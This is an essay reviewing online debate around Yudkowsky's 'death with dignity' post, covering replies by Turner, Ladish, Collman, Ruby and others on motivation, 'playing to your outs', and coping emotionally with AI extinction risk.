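Few people answered Turner directly. His post has 154 points from readers' votes and seven comments, while Yudkowsky's has 344 points and about 545 comments. One of the seven, by Joe Collman, warned about being too eager to win. Most of the others were about probability puzzles and how likely evolution was to produce human intelligence. People debated the issue more fully under Yudkowsky's post, under a reply to it that Ladish had published four days before Turner's post, and in essays that were still appearing in 2026.

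### Too dull or too easy?

Turner quoted the opening of AI_WAIFU's comment on Yudkowsky's post: "Fuck. That. Noise." AI_WAIFU thought that trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up, whatever the best course of action turned out to be. The commenter wanted a future with catgirls and a volcano lair, and would not work nearly as hard for dignity. If humanity survived, AI_WAIFU also didn't want to look back on having aimed for anything less.

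Turner and AI_WAIFU both thought that aiming for dignity would weaken people's efforts. AI_WAIFU found the goal too dull to work for, while Turner thought people could too easily claim to have met it. Another reader suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout Yudkowsky's post. That might satisfy AI_WAIFU, but it wouldn't address Turner's objection, because people can convince themselves just as easily that a plan is heroic.

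The commenter Vaniver defended Yudkowsky with a story about somebody who decides early in life to build a time machine. Evidence piles up that it can't be done, but the prize would be so immense that the person feels the stakes are too high to give up. Vaniver's point was that they would do better to accept how little they control and invent a flying car instead.

This is a problem for Turner too. He told people to search only for plans that win but didn't say when to abandon one, and somebody who can't bear to lose has a strong motive to overrate the plan they already have. However, the would-be time traveller can settle for a flying car, while people trying to prevent extinction have no comparable fallback and can only aim for smaller steps that might help somebody else succeed.

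One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI loved both the post and AI_WAIFU's comment. The colleague thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation, and advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. This advice is sensible but limited, because it is much easier for people to notice which attitude gets them working than which one leads to better plans.

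Readers also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's post had motivated them. One didn't expect it to make anybody happier or more productive, and asked why so many people had voted for it. Another said they had read the post and an alignment proposal that looked unworkable, and the two had convinced them that nobody knew what to do and that they should try to solve the problem themselves. They planned to spend four days on it that month, but expected it to remain a hobby because they lived in Europe and knew of no alignment organisations there. Ladish, however, had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail.

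All this is weak evidence about dignity points. The new recruit started work because the forecast was alarming, and the researcher lost heart because Yudkowsky kept rejecting people's plans. Neither mentioned the points. Turner had accepted the forecast, so he could agree that it drives some people to act and others to despair, while still thinking the points were a bad remedy.

### Playing to your outs

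Ladish also accepted the forecast for the sake of argument. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrowed an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an "out" is a card that would rescue a losing player. A player who is far enough behind does better to work out which draws could still win the game and then play as though one of them is coming, because limiting the damage, though tempting, will almost always lose.

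Suppose a player has 30 cards left in the deck. Drawing either of two cards would win the game next turn, but only if the player attacks with everything now. Attacking wins one game in fifteen and loses the rest immediately, while defending only delays the loss by a few turns. The player should attack, even though the game will probably end sooner and look worse.

Ladish thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. Dignity reminded him of patients who had stopped fighting, while "playing to your outs" made him think of a careful player who knows the odds and keeps trying until the game is over. He also wanted to keep hope, and found that thinking about a glorious future helped him get up in the morning.

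If Ladish was right, the two phrases imply the same actions, and people can pick whichever they find less depressing. Turner made the stronger claim that the aim itself affects which plans people find. Ladish's phrase still fits Turner's advice, since an out is by definition something that would win.

Ladish was more explicit than Turner about partial plans. He expected any plan for survival to need several things to go right, and thought it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others seemed unlikely to come together in time. He distinguished this from making a convenient assumption. For example, a researcher may work on detecting deception in AI systems because most successful plans would need it, without believing that the rest of any plan is in place.

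Collman objected that people facing AI, unlike *Magic* players, can't know all their outs. They will play to the outs they happen to think of, and may ruin others they never noticed. He suggested that anyone who adopts the phrase should first imagine somebody screaming at them that they will never know all their outs, until they fully absorb it.

Another commenter pointed out that one of a player's outs may be that the next few turns go better than expected. In the card game above, suppose the opponent has a one in five chance of holding a weak hand, and a defending player would win half of those games. Defending would then win one game in ten, which is better than one in fifteen, but a player who thought only about the two winning cards would miss that chance. The commenter concluded that if the real advice is to learn more about the state of the game, Ladish should drop the phrase. Ladish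 replied that finding outs is hard, but no harder than finding ways to increase dignity. He didn't know of any outs himself, and was working on things that outs might require.

Critics also worried that the phrase would encourage reckless plans. Ladish had written that most crazy or violent plans are dumb and unlikely to work. Collman answered that a harmful plan for buying time can look rational to somebody who assumes nobody else will find a better way, and that people make this assumption without noticing. Doing huge damage is also much easier than solving alignment. If a typical new worker raises humanity's chance of survival by 0.001 percentage points and one disastrous plan lowers it by a full point, it takes a thousand such workers to offset the plan.

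Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but thought that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect. The example isn't very reassuring, because the sect killed more than a dozen people in a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

A commenter noted that life differs from a card game, where the ugliest win is better than the best defeat. In life, the downsides of a plan that might work can outweigh its benefits. A drastic measure that improves the chance of survival by 2% may be worth a lot of pain, but the same measure may not be worth it for 0.02%. Turner's advice to search only for winning plans leaves out this comparison, although nothing in his post suggests that he wanted people to ignore the downsides.

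Another commenter doubted that the phrase would work for a large group. If a hundred people without shared leadership each played to their own outs, they would often get in each other's way. For instance, one might publish results to attract talented newcomers while another tried to keep them secret. Ladish, replying to other parts of the comment, said that having too few people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. He may be right, but people with good plans could still obstruct each other.

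Some readers preferred dignity for reasons that neither Ladish nor Turner had discussed. One expected that any miracle would have to come near the end, when dangerous AI was close and impossible to ignore. People who had already accepted that they would probably die might then stay calm while others panicked for the first time. Another reader thought Yudkowsky's post was better at getting people to face the facts and give up unethical shortcuts, but that many would do better daily work by thinking about outs. This reader had gone through a period of mourning in October 2017 and considered it important, but didn't want to carry that mood into every task. Using the two framings for different purposes seems more useful than choosing one for everything, because people may need a period of grief but still have to get work done each day.

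### Can people work hard on a plan they expect to fail?

Turner hoped to search for a winning plan while expecting to fail. Ruby, a LessWrong user, later gave a reason to doubt that many people can do this. In April 2022, Ruby had written *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, which told readers to be gentle with themselves, avoid rash or unilateral action and figure out what worked for them. Three years later he no longer thought this was a full answer, and wrote a longer one.

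In a footnote to *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby (2025) recalled Yudkowsky's claim that most people can't work hard on a plan if they feel it has less than a 70% chance of success. Ruby feared that many people who say their plan has a 3% chance feel at gut level that it is far more likely to work, and that this feeling keeps them going. Dignity points might avoid this problem because, although nobody can make a plan with a 70% chance of saving humanity, people can make one with a 70% chance of earning a point, and then they don't need to fool themselves.

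The 70% figure comes from Ruby's memory of a tweet or a Facebook thread, so it deserves little weight. The underlying worry is more serious, and Turner's history supports it. He later admitted that he had hidden from himself how doomed he thought alignment was. If this is common, some people who aim to win get their extra effort from the kind of false hope that Yudkowsky wanted to prevent.

People can also get achievable goals without dignity points. A researcher might estimate that a project has a 3% chance of mattering and an 80% chance of producing a clear result by June, and work towards the clear result. But then Turner's objection applies again, because a clear result is easier to get than a useful one, and the researcher may start choosing projects for their clear results.

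One option is to judge plans and people by different standards. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2023) collects advice for people distressed about AI, including Duncan Sabien's essay *A Way to Be Okay*. Sabien suggests that people define victory as having done the best they could with what they had. Extinction would still be a tragedy, but it couldn't undermine their sense of who they were. Sabien was writing about how to live with the outcome, although the advice sounds like the attitude that Turner rejected. A researcher could ask whether each plan would work, and only afterwards ask whether they had done their best.

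Scammell and DivineMango list Turner's and Ladish's posts under determination and Yudkowsky's under wellbeing. The placement of Yudkowsky's post is a little odd, since he proposed dignity points largely to keep people working, but it may reflect how readers had come to use the advice.

### What to do with the feelings

Like Turner, Ruby didn't think a grim forecast had to ruin everything else, but he was more suspicious of attempts to feel better. He thought it legitimate to change a feeling by correcting a false belief or changing the world, but objected to adopting a comforting falsehood or turning one's attention away in a way that makes one worse at dealing with the problem. Otherwise he recommended letting unpleasant feelings stay, because people can tolerate almost all of them and fighting them makes things worse. He still enjoyed meals, music and time with his young daughter, though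 sometimes a little less because doom was on his mind.

Ruby's practical conclusions were close to Turner's. He didn't think a good person would retire to the countryside while there was some chance of success, and he described his own work as "creating space for miracles". But he thought a bad outlook should change how people divide their time, because sacrificing the present makes less sense when humanity is on the flat part of the success curve than when it is on the steep part. This is a reasonable exception to Turner's claim that good plans look alike in doomed and hopeful worlds.

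In December 2025, Yudkowsky described how he himself coped in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. He gave three methods and predicted that almost nobody would be able to copy them. He refuses to become a character who goes mad in the face of impending doom, because he finds that a boring cliché. He also remembers that the end of the world is not about him, and he simply decides to stay sane.

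He compared the decision to a trick he occasionally uses to get out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few moments and lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he doesn't have to persuade himself that he is more likely to get up than experience suggests. Similarly, he avoids telling himself that stress will make him do something stupid, since he thinks people do some crazy things because they expect to.

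These methods are closer to Turner's 2022 post than to dignity points, which the essay doesn't mention. Like Turner, Yudkowsky refuses to act out a tragedy and treats part of his reaction as something he can choose, without changing his forecast. Turner went further, hoping to make the remaining years exciting and to become stronger. Raymond Arnold, who had asked for the essay, had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about the risk and found it helpful to remember that he could choose not to be.

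Kaj Sotala replied that other people may have a different difficulty. Someone who finds meaning in leaving a mark on the world may not know how to respond sanely if there will be no world left. They need something to do as well as something to avoid. One answer in the discussion was to start with a plan to stay still and die quietly, which is already better than going crazy, and to replace it whenever a better plan turns up. Turner's post is more helpful here because it suggests working on friendships, skills and institutions.

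People also disagree about how much they should look at the danger. Ruby chose to be what he calls a "Looker", because he thinks most people spend far too little time facing doom and he would rather err in the other direction. Michelle Hutchinson took nearly the opposite view in *Feelings about the end of the world* (2026). She fears she will break if she stares too hard at the possibility of her son dying before he grows up. She still wants to understand the risks in concrete terms, but thinks her duty is to help improve the world, not to feel its sadness. She compares this to measuring the sun's brightness with instruments to avoid going blind.

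Turner's argument supports Hutchinson more than Ruby. Someone trying to open the vault needs to know how thick the door is and how much time is left, but doesn't need to keep imagining the funeral. Ruby's warning still applies to anyone who stops checking the door and the time because the answers are upsetting.

Hutchinson also mentions a friend who expects doom soon and keeps herself calm and working by staying in the frame of "we will win". She may be feeling determined while remembering the odds, as Turner recommended, or she may believe at gut level that her plan will probably work, as Ruby feared. Her description of her own mood doesn't show which, and the case for every approach here rests on similar self-reports. Nobody in these discussions compared the plans that people made under different framings. The sample is also skewed, because people who read Yudkowsky's forecast, gave up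 and changed careers had little reason to come back and write about it.
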